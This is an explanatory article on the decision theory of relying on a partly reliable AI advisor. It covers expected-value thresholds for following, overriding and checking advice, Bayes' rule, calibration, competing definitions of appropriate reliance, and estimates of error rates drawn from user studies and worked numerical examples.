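# When relying on a partly reliable AI advisor is rational

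## An advisor whose errors cannot be seen in advance

Relying on AI advice means adopting an AI system's recommended answer as one's own decision. A doctor reading a breast scan, a bank officer ruling on a loan and someone looking up a date on Google may all see such an answer before they settle on theirs. The AI system is an *advisor* in these cases because it recommends an answer and a person makes the final decision. Psychologists first studied this arrangement between people. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes their framework, in which a "judge" receives advice from an "advisor" and decides what to do with it. The decision is easy if the advisor is always right or its mistakes are obvious, but hard if the advisor is right nine times in ten and its wrong answers look just like its right ones.

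Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries at the top of its results page, come close to being an advisor of this kind. In February 2026 the start-up Oumi ran 4,326 test searches and found the summaries right in 91% of them, according to The Star's *How accurate are Google’s AI overviews?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report. One search was for when Bob Marley's home became a museum. The summary gave 1987, but the museum opened in May 1986. Of the three pages it linked to, one had no date, one was inexact and one gave both years. A reader could not have taken these weak sources as a sign of error, because 56% of the correct answers also linked to pages that did not fully support them. Google objected that the test contained mistakes and did not resemble what people search for. The 91% figure may well be wrong for ordinary searches, but a more accurate overall rate would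 not have shown the person asking about the museum that this answer was wrong.

An advisor's *error rate* is the share of its answers that are wrong over a stated set of cases, so 91% accuracy means an error rate of 9%. The person asking about the museum didn't know the *error location*, meaning which particular answers are wrong. Narrowing the set of cases gives a better estimate of the error rate but doesn't locate the errors. *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (Stanford HAI, 2026), an audit of six chatbots on same-day news, reports average accuracy between 88.9% and 91.3% for five of six regional news services and 79.3% for the Hindi one. Someone asking in Hindi should use the Hindi figure, but they would then know only that about one answer in five is wrong, not which ones.

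### What the person can do

The person has four options when given a single answer. They can *follow* the advice. They can *override* it by keeping or choosing a different answer. They can *check* it first by opening the sources, redoing the work or asking someone else. They can also *pass the case on* to somebody better placed, which includes declining to answer at all.

Researchers who model the choice usually include two or three of these. In *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), a person either accepts the AI's answer or puts in the effort to solve the case alone. The paper shows that saving this effort can make accepting rational even when the person's own answer would be slightly better. Biswas (2026), in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, adds verification as a separate action that takes more effort as the task gets harder. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) also include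 verification in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, where a worker who detects an AI error has to redo the task and may get it wrong too. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (2026) studies which items to escalate from the AI to human review, which uses far more resources. Checking uses some resources in every model that includes it, so always checking is not necessarily the careful choice.

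Once an AI answer is on the screen, people seem to forget that they can pass the case on. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 participants answered difficult questions and could always decline. Access to AI advice nearly eliminated declining, whether participants asked for the advice or were simply shown it. Participants with AI advice were also correct only about a third as often as those without it, but the researchers had designed the questions so that the advice was wrong, so that figure doesn't apply to ordinary use. The drop in "I don't know" answers is more worrying. Rewarding accuracy and penalising errors led participants with AI advice to decline more often, but still less often than those without it.

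### One thousand cases

Some invented numbers make the problem concrete. Suppose a person and an AI each judge the same 1,000 yes-or-no cases:

| | Person right | Person wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI right** | 740 | 160 | 900 |
| **AI wrong** | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| **Total** | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

Because there are only two possible answers, the person and the AI disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong. This happens in 220 cases, 160 where only the AI is right and 60 where only the person is. They agree in the other 780, and in 40 of those they are both wrong. A person who ignores the AI gets 800 right, and a person who always follows it gets 900. Someone who knew which answer was right in every disagreement would get 960, so choosing between the two answers can yield at most 60 more correct answers than always following the AI.

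The same pattern can occur in real data. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) compared the majority vote of human judges with an AI on 952 test items. Only the humans were right on 85 of them, so perfect selection between the two would have raised accuracy to 77.8%, 8.9 percentage points above the AI alone. The paper's hybrid system gained only 0.4 of those points.

*Expected value* is the standard way to compare options when the outcome is uncertain: multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. Let a right answer be worth 1 and a wrong one 0. Before the person has formed a view of their own, following the AI is worth 0.9 per case. Once they find that they disagree with it, following is worth 160/220, or about 0.73, and overriding is worth 60/220, or about 0.27. (If some mistakes are much worse than others, the values change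 and the answer may change with them.)

*Odds* express the same probabilities as a ratio. The odds that the AI is right are 900 to 100, or 9 to 1, over all the cases. Among the disagreements they are 160 to 60, or about 2.7 to 1.

*Bayes' rule* connects the two figures. It multiplies the old odds that the AI is right by a ratio: how probable the evidence is if the AI is right, divided by how probable it is if the AI is wrong. Here the evidence is the person's disagreement. The person disagrees in 160 of the 900 cases in which the AI is right (17.8%) and in 60 of the 100 in which it is wrong (60%), so the new odds are 9 × (0.178 / 0.6), or about 2.7 to 1. Disagreement raises the chance of an AI error from 10% to 27%, which is not enough to make overriding the AI the better bet. Agreement raises the odds that the AI is right to 740 to 40, or 18.5 to 1.

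*Calibration* is how closely an advisor's stated confidence matches how often it is right at that confidence. If the AI in the example attached "90% sure" to each of its 1,000 answers, it would be perfectly calibrated over the whole set, but its confidence wouldn't help anyone find the 100 errors. That requires *discrimination*, which is how well a signal separates an advisor's right answers from its wrong ones. An advisor that is calibrated over a set of cases also may not be calibrated over a part of it. In the 220 disagreements, the AI would still say "90% sure", but it is right only 73% of the time.

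*Complementarity* means that a person and an AI together do better than either does alone. In the example, the pair has to get at least 901 cases right, so even a large improvement from the person's 800 to 890 with the AI's help would fall short. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) treats complementarity as something a pair either has or lacks, based on its measured errors, and notes that a pair may also arrive at an answer neither of them proposed at first. In a yes-or-no task, that would mean correcting a mistake they both made at first, which is the only way to get more than 960 cases right.

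A human and an AI can both be well calibrated and still not achieve complementarity. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) proved in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that any fixed rule for turning the calibrated probabilities of two or more judges into a yes or a no will sometimes do worse than the least accurate judge, unless it practically always defers to the same one. Their result leaves open some arrangements, such as having one party step in only on the other's obvious errors.

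### Two definitions of appropriate reliance

A person's *reliance level* is how often they take the advisor's answer when it differs from their own. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, count only disagreements because when a person already agrees with the AI, their answer doesn't show whether they rely on it. Deciding what the level should be is harder. Researchers call the right level "appropriate reliance", but they use the term for two quite different things.

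Under the more common definition, a person relies appropriately if they accept the advisor's answers when these turn out right and reject them when they turn out wrong. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) turns this into two scores. The first is the share of cases in which a person who started out wrong switches to the AI's correct answer, and the second is the share in which a person who started out right keeps their answer when the AI's is incorrect. Of the 22 experimental studies reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), ten used these scores or their underlying idea, ten used a simpler count of right answers rejected and wrong ones accepted, and two used a scheme based on whether the AI's influence helped or harmed. Researchers can apply any of these measures only once they know the correct answer.

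Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, call this *outcome-graded* reliance and propose a *strategy-graded* alternative, in which reliance is appropriate if the person accepts the advice when they should expect the AI to do better than they would, and rejects it otherwise. Guo and colleagues define the standard precisely as what a rational decision-maker would do with the same information, updating by Bayes' rule and choosing the answer with the higher expected payoff. The strategy-graded sense of "appropriate reliance" is the one that works as advice to the person deciding.

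The running example shows how much the definitions can differ. Take a person who cannot tell one disagreement from another and follows the AI in all 220. No other policy available to them has a higher expected number of right answers. Yet on Schemmer and colleagues' scores they get 100% for switching to correct advice and 0% for resisting incorrect advice, which looks like serious over-reliance. Suppose they respond by following the AI in a random 73% of disagreements, because that is how often it is right. Their score for resisting incorrect advice rises from 0% to 27%, but their expected number of right answers falls from 900 to about 873.

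Fok and Weld argue that a bad outcome does not make reliance inappropriate, just as it was not inappropriate to see the best doctor in the world if the treatment happened to go badly. Two loan applications may be identical in every recorded detail and get the same AI recommendation, yet one borrower repays and the other defaults. If reliance is graded by outcome, following the advice was appropriate for one and inappropriate for the other, though nobody could have told them apart. Similarly, an unsure person who is right 60% of the time should follow an AI that is right 99.999% of the time, and one rare failure does not make that a bad decision. Biswas gives a numerical example of the same effect. Suppose an AI is fully right with probability 0.8, half right with probability 0.1 and wrong with probability 0.1, and accepting its answer is the best available action. A person who accepts loses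 nothing compared with the best policy, but the usual hindsight measure still records an average over-reliance of 0.15 per case.

No one can follow the rule "accept the answer if it is right", because a person who could tell whether the answer was right would not need the advice. A usable rule has to depend on things the person can observe at the time, such as the advisor's record, the details of the case and their own view of it, and only the strategy-graded definition does this.

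Schemmer and colleagues accept much of this. They write that if an AI's errors are random and undetectable, people should always follow whichever of the two performs better on average, and they call perfect scores a "theoretical goal". They are interested in systematic errors, which a person might learn to spot. However, they then define appropriate reliance as achieving complementarity, which requires scoring higher than the AI alone. A person who follows the AI in every disagreement scores 900, the same as the AI, and so fails this test even if no better strategy was available.

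Outcome grading has a practical advantage, because a researcher who knows the correct answers can compute it directly. To apply the rational standard, Guo and colleagues have to estimate what someone could have inferred from the available signals, and where nearly every case is unique they can only give upper and lower bounds. But outcome grading can mislead. They point out that people working with an AI often do worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they followed it too little, yet when the same experiments are graded by outcome, their main error appears to be accepting wrong advice, that is, following it too much. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an outcome-graded score that rose from 61.8% to 66.9% as participants saw more detailed advice, but the paper attributes the differences to how often participants followed the AI, with no improvement in telling good advice from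 bad. The AI was right in 75% of trials, so a participant who accepted all of its advice without reading it would have scored 75%.

Strategy grading also has a weakness, because "the same information" can mean different things. Fok and Weld list several things a person might go on. Past performance alone can justify following the better party every time, so it can never yield complementarity. Details of the case can help more. Experienced photographers, for example, generally trust a camera's automatic exposure but override it in snow. The recommendation itself can also help, if the advisor is rarely wrong when it answers "yes" but often wrong when it answers "no". If a person had such a clue and missed it, Guo and colleagues count that as a loss, because their rational decision-maker perceives all the available information perfectly. This demanding standard is probably best read as an upper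 limit on what the information allows.

It also means that no single reliance level is right for the 1,000 cases. If the person knows only that they disagree with the AI, the rational level is 100%, which gives 900 right answers. If they also have a perfect clue to who is right, the rational level is 73% (160 of the 220 disagreements), which gives 960. The person who followed the AI in a random 73% of disagreements had the same reliance level but could expect only 873.

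## Whether to follow, ignore or check the advice

In the 1,000 cases, a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, so the person should take whichever answer is more likely to be right. In most real decisions, the harm from a wrong answer is much larger or much smaller than the benefit from a right one. The stakes then determine how reliable the advice has to be and how much effort to put into checking it.

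### Acting on advice

Suppose an AI recommends an action and the alternative is to do nothing. Let p be the probability that the advice is right, B the benefit of acting on it if it is right, and H the harm of acting on it if it is wrong. Both B and H compare acting with doing nothing. Acting gains B with probability p and loses H with probability 1 − p, so it has a positive expected value when pB > (1 − p)H. Rearranging gives a threshold:

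p > H / (H + B)

Even quite unreliable advice can pass this test. Suppose an AI suggests a setting that might fix a broken printer. Trying it takes one minute, and if it works, the person comes out nine minutes ahead. With H = 1 and B = 9, the threshold is 10%, so a suggestion that is right 30% of the time is worth trying. Trying it saves an average of 0.3 × 9 − 0.7 × 1 = 2 minutes.

Even fairly reliable advice may not be worth following. Suppose an AI marks files as safe to delete. Deleting a useless file saves $1 in storage, but deleting a needed one costs $19. Following the advice saves money on average only if it is right more than 95% of the time. If it is right 90% of the time, a person who follows it loses an average of 0.1 × 19 − 0.9 × 1 = $1 per file. To decide whether to act on the advice, a person therefore needs to know its accuracy and have some idea of the harm when it is wrong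 (H) and the benefit when it is right (B).

### Overriding it

The alternative to following the AI is often to override it with a different answer. In the running example, the person is right in 60 of the 220 disagreements and the AI in 160, so the odds that the person is right are 60 to 160. Overriding the AI is the better choice only if further evidence raises these odds above 1 to 1. By Bayes' rule, that evidence must be more than 160/60, or about 2.67, times as likely if the person is right as if the AI is.

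The odds of 60 to 160 already account for the disagreement, so to reach the 2.67, the person needs evidence that sets this disagreement apart from the others. Feeling sure may not be enough. Suppose they feel sure in 45 of the 60 disagreements in which they are right (75%) and in 80 of the 160 in which they are wrong (50%). The ratio of 75% to 50% is only 1.5, and if they overrode the AI whenever they felt sure, they would be right 45 times and wrong 80 times.

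First-hand knowledge might be a better guide to when to override the advice. Suppose the person has met the loan applicant in 40 of the 60 disagreements where the person is right and in 16 of the 160 where the person is wrong. Having met the applicant is then about 6.7 times as common when the person is right as when the person is wrong. Overriding the advice in only these 56 cases gains 40 right answers and loses 16, which raises the total number of right answers from 900 to 924.

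The same count works for any pattern of overrides in a yes-or-no task. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, count a final decision as correct if the person either followed right advice or overrode wrong advice. So the person beats the AI alone only if more than half of their overrides are right. Someone who overrides the AI in a random half of the 220 disagreements can expect 30 right overrides and 80 wrong ones, which leaves them with 850 correct answers instead of the AI's 900.

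What went wrong for this person depends on what they could have known. Guo and colleagues distinguish losses caused by overriding too often or too rarely from losses caused by overriding in the wrong cases. If the person had no way to tell one disagreement from another, the whole loss of 50 comes from overriding too often. If they had a perfect clue to who was right, they could have scored 960, which is 110 more than they did. They could have reached 910 while still making 110 overrides by choosing the cases well, so 60 of the missing answers come from poor selection and the other 50 from overriding too often.

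The test changes when one mistake is worse than the other. Suppose an AI reads a scan as clear, the doctor suspects a tumour, and missing a tumour is ten times as bad as an unnecessary follow-up. If the odds of a tumour were still 60 to 160, the doctor should order the follow-up without seeking further evidence, because 60 × 10 is more than 160 × 1. Following the AI would be the better choice only if further evidence favoured it by more than 3.75 to 1.

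### Checking it

A check costs c in money or time. Let e be the probability that the AI's answer is wrong, d the chance that the check catches an error, and L the loss from an error that nobody catches. Checking avoids an average loss of e × d × L, so it pays if

c < e × d × L

Suppose a check costs $20 and catches 80% of errors, and each uncaught error costs $500. Checking pays when the error rate is above 20 / (0.8 × 500), which is 5%. The AI in the running example has an error rate of 10%. Checking all 1,000 cases costs $20,000 and catches 80 of the 100 errors, which avoids $40,000 in losses. The net saving is $20,000, and 980 answers are right. Always choosing the right answer when either the person or the AI has it would get only 960 right, because a check can also catch mistakes they both made.

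This calculation assumes that a caught error costs nothing further. That is reasonable for a yes-or-no question, where ruling out one answer leaves the other. In other tasks, somebody still has to find the right answer. If that takes $100 of work, catching an error saves only $400, the break-even error rate rises to 6.25%, and the net saving falls to $12,000. The net saving falls further if the person sometimes gets the redone task wrong.

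Checks can also introduce errors. If this one wrongly rejected 2% of the AI's 900 right answers, it would create 18 new errors costing $9,000. The net saving would be only $11,000, even if repairs were free.

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out how long a person should spend checking. In this model, the chance of having missed an error falls exponentially with checking time, and the person should stop when another minute of checking would save less than a minute of expected work later. In Lijo's example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and a missed error adds ten hours (600 minutes) of work later. Checking therefore saves time on average if more than 5 / (600 − 10), or about 0.85%, of the AI's drafts contain an error.

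The formula gives about 12 minutes of checking per draft if the AI errs in 10% of them, and under one minute if it errs in 1%. Oddly, the same share of drafts goes out with an error in both cases, namely 0.85%. A more accurate AI saves the person time but doesn't make the finished work more accurate until its error rate drops below 0.85%, when checking stops altogether. (This exact result depends on the exponential assumption. In a variant in which the checker stops at the first error found, a better AI leads to slightly more errors in the finished work.)

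Underestimating the AI's error rate wastes more time than overestimating it. A person who thinks the AI errs a tenth as often as it really does saves about 12 minutes per draft at first, but the errors they miss turn this into a net loss of 33.5 minutes. A person who thinks it errs ten times as often as it does loses only about seven minutes. It also takes a lot of evidence to justify not checking. In this example, a person would need to audit 352 drafts in a row without finding an error to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.85%.

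Lijo tested part of the model on an AI reviewer that checked AI-written briefs against company filings. When told the true error rate, the reviewer checked more as the rate rose, though it switched almost all at once from checking nothing to checking everything. When told the error rate was a tenth of its true value, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and missed a wrong figure in 22.5% of briefs, up from none. These results aren't evidence about people, because the reviewer was a single model with explicit costs in its instructions.

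### What information is worth

The checking rule applies a more general idea, the *value of information*, which is the expected value of a person's best decision with the information minus that of their best decision without it. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never has a negative expected value for someone who updates by Bayes' rule and picks the option with the highest expected value. Such information has a positive value only if it could change what they do.

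Advice that could never change the action is therefore worth nothing, however accurate it is. In the printer example, the person should try any suggestion with more than a 10% chance of working. If they already know that the chance is between 20% and 60%, finding the exact figure would waste effort.

Forming an opinion before deciding whether to check the AI's answer can be useless for the same reason. Suppose the person does this for each of the 1,000 cases. The AI is wrong in 40 of the 780 cases where they agree with it (5.1%) and in 60 of the 220 where they disagree (27%). Both rates are above the 5% break-even rate for the $20 check, so the person should check every case, whether or not they agree with the AI.

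If the check costs $30, the break-even rate rises to 7.5% and only the disagreements are worth checking. Checking only those saves a net $17,400, compared with $10,000 for checking everything. The person's opinion is now worth $7.40 per case because they can use it to decide which cases to check. The AI's stated confidence might serve the same purpose.

Guo and colleagues use the same idea to measure how much a person and an AI could gain from working together. They subtract the score of the better party alone from the expected score of a rational decision-maker who sees the details of each case and both answers. In the running example, this gain is zero if the person cannot tell one disagreement from another, 24 right answers if they know when they have met the applicant, and 60 with a perfect clue.

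Good's result applies to ideal decision-makers. Real people can do worse with more information if they misread it or give it too much weight, and some of the experiments below suggest that they do.

### Whose loss it is

The person who checks often doesn't bear the full loss from an error. Suppose an uncaught error costs a company $500 but costs the responsible employee only the equivalent of $100, and a check catches 80% of errors but takes $20 worth of the employee's own time. Checking then benefits the employee only when the error rate is above 25%. At an error rate of 10%, the employee has no reason to check, although the company would gain $40 per case if they did.

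Huang and colleagues analyse this conflict with a general model in which perfectly rational workers choose what share of tasks to hand to the AI and how hard to check its output. Each worker's payoff is linear in the share handed over, so the best share is almost always none or all. One worker may therefore hand over everything while another, with almost the same ability to catch errors, hands over nothing. In this model, AI access never makes workers worse off by their own standards, but it can make them less valuable to their employer, because some hand over everything and check too little.

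One remedy is to make workers bear more of the loss from bad advice. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) gives the example of lawyers, who now check AI-written briefs before filing them because courts have punished colleagues for submitting invented citations.

Bonuses for accuracy are less promising when the AI is already good. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves that if pay depends only on observed accuracy, the cost of keeping people checking grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero. Under the checking rule, a worker who pays $20 for a check that catches 80% of errors needs a bonus of at least $20 / (0.8 × e) per correct answer, where e is the AI's error rate. That is $250 at an error rate of 10%, $2,500 at 1% and $25,000 at 0.1%. An employer with $500 at stake wouldn't want the checks at the lower two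 rates, but a hospital or an airline with more at stake might.

### Cheap and expensive checks

For some tasks, checking an answer is far easier than finding it. Fok and Weld give the example of a maze. Deciding whether it has a way out may take a long search, but if the AI draws a path, anyone can trace it and see whether it crosses a wall. They compare this to NP-complete problems in computer science, for which every known method of finding a solution can take exponentially long, while checking a proposed solution is quick.

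Computer-checked proofs are perhaps the clearest case. A proof checker accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the earlier ones. The check takes almost no effort and catches practically every faulty step, so a mathematician can use an AI whose first attempts usually fail. They still have to make sure that the formal statement means what they intended. Software tests also take little effort to run, but they catch only the errors that somebody thought to test for, so d may be well below 1.

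Even a very poor advisor can be useful if its advice is easy to check. Fok and Weld imagine a person who sorts images into 1,000 categories with 80% accuracy and an AI that gets 10% right. If the person can see at once whether the AI's answer is right, they can accept the correct answers and sort the remaining images themselves, which raises their accuracy to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%.

Some checks can confirm a claim but not refute it. If the AI's path through a maze crosses a wall, the path is wrong, but the maze may still have an exit. Similarly, a theorem may be true even if the AI's proof of it fails.

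At the other extreme, checking the advice takes as much work as doing the task without the AI, or is impossible. Checking whether a summary leaves out anything important may require reading the whole document. A judge deciding whether to release a defendant cannot check a prediction that the defendant will reoffend. In such cases, proper checking is either impossible or leaves little or no time saved, so the person has to choose between trusting the AI and doing without it.

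Even a moderately long check limits how much time an accurate AI can save. In 2025 OpenAI announced that frontier models could complete the professional tasks in its GDPval test roughly 100 times faster than experts. Lijo points out that the GDPval paper put the speed-up for GPT-5 at 1.12 to 1.39 times once an expert reviewed each output and redid the failures. Even if every output had been right, review time would have limited the speed-up to 3.6 times.

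Scientific papers also take a lot of work to check. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) notes that AI can produce plausible papers with little effort, while every reader who wants to rely on one has to reconstruct its argument. An author who makes the argument easier to check does that work once and saves effort for every later reader.

### How people respond to the cost of checking

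In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) tested whether people weigh the effort of checking as this kind of model assumes. In five experiments, 731 participants had to pick the true exit of a maze from four candidates, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right about 80% of the time. The researchers measured over-reliance as how often participants accepted a wrong suggestion.

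Participants who saw only the AI's suggestion over-relied on it more in harder mazes. Highlighting the AI's proposed path reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, where checking without it took the most work, but made no clear difference in small and medium ones. Writing the path in words instead ("left, up, right") removed the benefit. In a small follow-up, the researchers coloured the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 participants who saw this version accepted a wrong answer.

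Participants also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct maze earned them 50 cents than when it earned one cent, as the checking rule predicts. If the AI is wrong a fifth of the time, even a perfect check is worth at most ten cents on a 50-cent maze and a fifth of a cent on a one-cent maze. At the study's usual pay of $12 an hour, participants would earn the first amount in 30 seconds and the second in less than one second. Some of what the researchers counted as over-reliance was therefore probably a sensible decision not to check.

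The maze experiments flatter explanations in one respect, because whenever the AI was wrong, its path visibly ran through a wall. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, used a more realistic task in which a cheaper check could also be a worse one. They asked 162 people to judge facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from science articles, of which 30% were wrong. Participants saw either the full article, three passages retrieved from it, or another AI's explanation of whether the answer was right. The last two columns below follow from the acceptance and accuracy rates in the paper:

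| What participants saw | Seconds per correct judgement | Wrong answers they caught | Right answers they rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | about 74% | about 9% |
| Retrieved passages | 33.0 | about 81% | about 16% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | about 41% | about 2% |

The AI explanation made checking fastest, but participants who used it missed more than half of the errors. In the checking rule, it lowered both c and d. These participants were as confident in their judgements as the others, so they probably didn't notice. The passages look like the better compromise, although their users rejected more right answers and may have done somewhat worse than readers of the full article on questions that required a list or a summary. The participants were members of the public judging errors that the researchers had planted, so professionals with more at stake might be more careful.

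Small inconveniences may deter people from checking advice more than the time they take would suggest. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people an AI's verdicts on factual claims, with two evidence documents one click away in the same window. Of the participants, 64% opened both documents for every claim they judged, and three never opened any. In earlier studies with links to outside pages, 10–28% of participants clicked on them. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of convenience, because Warren and colleagues also set a task that centred on judging the AI. Their participants used the AI's verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% of the time when it was wrong.

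Ordinary chatbots make their answers hard to check because they rarely link to sources. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied 489,283 exchanges from two collections of real conversations. Among the AI answers that qualified for the analysis, 31.9% contained wording that attributed information to a source, but only 1.33% gave a web address. A reader who wanted to check an answer without one would have had to find the source first.

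People often don't check references even when a chatbot provides them. In the user study in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026), participants hovered over about 22% of ChatGPT's references and clicked on about 12%, and they paid even less attention to other systems' references. People describe themselves as more careful than this. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38% of participants said they always verify what a chatbot tells them, 51% said they do so selectively, and 11% said they never do. Those who check selectively said they consider the stakes, among other things, as the checking rule recommends.

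However, higher stakes don't fully protect people from faulty advice. Shaw and Nave, in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, found that faulty AI advice lowered accuracy even when participants' pay depended on their answers. In their third experiment, of 450 participants, half got a 20-cent bonus and immediate feedback on each answer. This raised the rate at which they rejected faulty advice from 20% to 42%, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. The feedback may explain much of the increase, since it showed participants that the AI could be wrong.

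People may also copy each other's reliance on AI. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* describes a simulated network of users who are more inclined to accept AI answers when they see others doing so. In the simulation, making verification easier was not enough to prevent widespread over-reliance, because users still saw their peers accepting answers unchecked. Making verification visible to others did prevent it. Nobody seems to have tested this in real workplaces yet, but it would be easy to try.

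People who check an AI's advice don't necessarily check it well. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 87% of participants used at least one fact-checking tool, yet over-reliance persisted, and visiting more outside pages did not predict higher accuracy. The researchers think the chatbot's answer had anchored participants' judgement by the time they looked elsewhere. If so, the d in the checking rule depends partly on when a person checks, and someone who forms a view before reading the AI's answer may catch more of its errors.

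## Estimating the error rate for one's own cases

The rules for following and checking advice all depend on how often the AI is wrong. A published error rate can serve as a first estimate, but it comes from a limited number of test cases, usually drawn from other people's work. Before using it, a person needs to know how precise it is and how closely the test cases resemble their own.

### How much a small test can show

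An AI that gets 10 of 100 test cases wrong has an observed error rate of 10%. Its true error rate over an unlimited supply of similar cases may be different, since another 100 cases might have produced 6 errors or 15. A *95% confidence interval* gives a range of plausible true rates, using a method that would capture the true rate in 95% of repeated tests. A good choice for error rates is the *Wilson interval*. If r is the observed error rate, n the number of cases and z = 1.96, its two ends are

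(r ± z√(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²) + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

If the advisor makes 10 errors in 100 cases, the 95% Wilson interval for its error rate is 5.5% to 17.4%. The interval is 2.8% to 30.1% for 2 errors in 20 cases, and 8.3% to 12.0% for 100 errors in 1,000. Halving the width takes about four times as many cases.

Whether 100 cases are enough depends on the decision. The $20 check in the previous section is worth its price if the error rate is above 5%. The whole interval, from 5.5% to 17.4%, is above that, so the person can start checking without testing more cases. The $30 check is worth its price only if the error rate is above 7.5%, which is inside the interval, so testing more cases could change the decision.

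An AI can pass a test without any errors and still make them in other cases. If its true error rate were 3%, it would get through 100 cases without an error about 5% of the time (0.97^100). No errors in 100 cases is therefore compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. More generally, the upper limit after n cases without an error is about 3/n, which is why Lijo's example required 352 drafts to rule out an error rate above 0.85%.

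The interval in most textbooks, r ± 1.96√(r(1 − r)/n), works badly for small tests. If the AI makes no errors, the interval has zero width, as if the result were certain. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of tests of AIs whose true accuracy they knew. With 100 cases, the textbook 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Wilson intervals or a simple Bayesian alternative. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reports that in simulations with 15 cases, an interval closely related to the textbook one contained the true value 72% of the time and the Wilson interval 96%.

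Even the Wilson interval assumes that the cases are independent. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) tested language models in strategic games, where many trials shared the same prompt and game. Accounting for this widened the intervals for individual models by a median factor of 4.1, which is what one would expect from about a seventeenth as many independent cases. A person who tests an AI with 100 questions about five documents may therefore learn much less than from one question about each of 100 documents.

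### Base rates

An error rate averages over an AI's "yes" and "no" answers, and one kind may be wrong far more often than the other. Suppose a medical AI says "yes" for 90% of people who have a condition (its *sensitivity*) and "no" for 90% of people who don't (its *specificity*). Its overall error rate is always 10%, but how much to trust a "yes" depends on the *base rate*, which is how common the condition is among the people tested.

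Suppose 1% of 10,000 people have the condition. The AI says "yes" for 90 of the 100 who have it and for 990 of the 9,900 who don't. Only 90 of its 1,080 "yes" answers, or 8.3%, are right. Bayes' rule gives the same result. The odds start at 1 to 99, and a "yes" is nine times as likely if the person has the condition (0.9 / 0.1), so the new odds are 1 to 11.

| Base rate | Overall error rate | "Yes" answers that are right | "No" answers that are right |
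|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| 10% | 10% | 50% | 98.8% |
| 1% | 10% | 8.3% | 99.9% |

With a base rate of 1%, an AI that said "no" to everyone would have an error rate of 1% and would be useless. But a "yes" that is usually wrong can still be worth acting on. By the threshold in the previous section, a person should act on a "yes" that is right 8.3% of the time if the benefit of acting when it is right is more than 11 times the harm of acting when it is wrong. A cheap follow-up test for a serious disease could easily meet that condition.

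People often give base rates too little weight, which psychologists call *base-rate neglect*. AI systems can have a similar problem if one answer dominates their training data (*class imbalance*). von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) studied the two together in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*. They asked 46 people in the UK to decide whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. Participants saw ten symptoms, gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and could then revise their own. They did this 60 times with an AI trained on equal numbers of the three diseases and 60 times with one whose training cases were about 90% dengue. The researchers told participants that colds were very common and dengue very rare, and selected the trials so that each AI was right exactly half the time.

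When participants were initially wrong and the AI was right, they switched to its answer 55% of the time with the balanced AI but only 12% with the unbalanced one. When they were initially right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer 58% of the time with the balanced AI and 75% with the unbalanced one. They may have noticed that the unbalanced AI suggested dengue too often and begun to dismiss its advice altogether.

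The unbalanced AI's bias influenced participants anyway. Compared with the balanced AI's advice, its advice doubled the odds that they would choose dengue over a cold. As the trials went on, they also chose dengue more often in their first answers, which they gave before seeing the advice for that patient. The evidence of base-rate neglect is less clear. Before receiving advice, participants chose dengue less often than a cold, as they should have, but chose influenza about as often as a cold. However, the balanced AI's cases included equal numbers of the three diseases, so a participant who relied on the stated base rates and never answered "dengue" would have got about a third of them wrong.

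### The reference-class problem

Every case belongs to many groups. A loan applicant may be self-employed, under 30 and new to the bank, and the AI may have a different error rate for each group. Deciding which group's rate to use is the *reference-class problem*.

The same problem affects calibration. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) defines calibration relative to a way of grouping cases. The probability an AI gives for a case has to equal the average true probability in that case's group. If all cases form a single group, an AI can meet this standard by giving the overall rate for every case. If every case is its own group, the AI has to give the true probability for each one. A claim that an AI is well calibrated therefore means little without a description of the groups.

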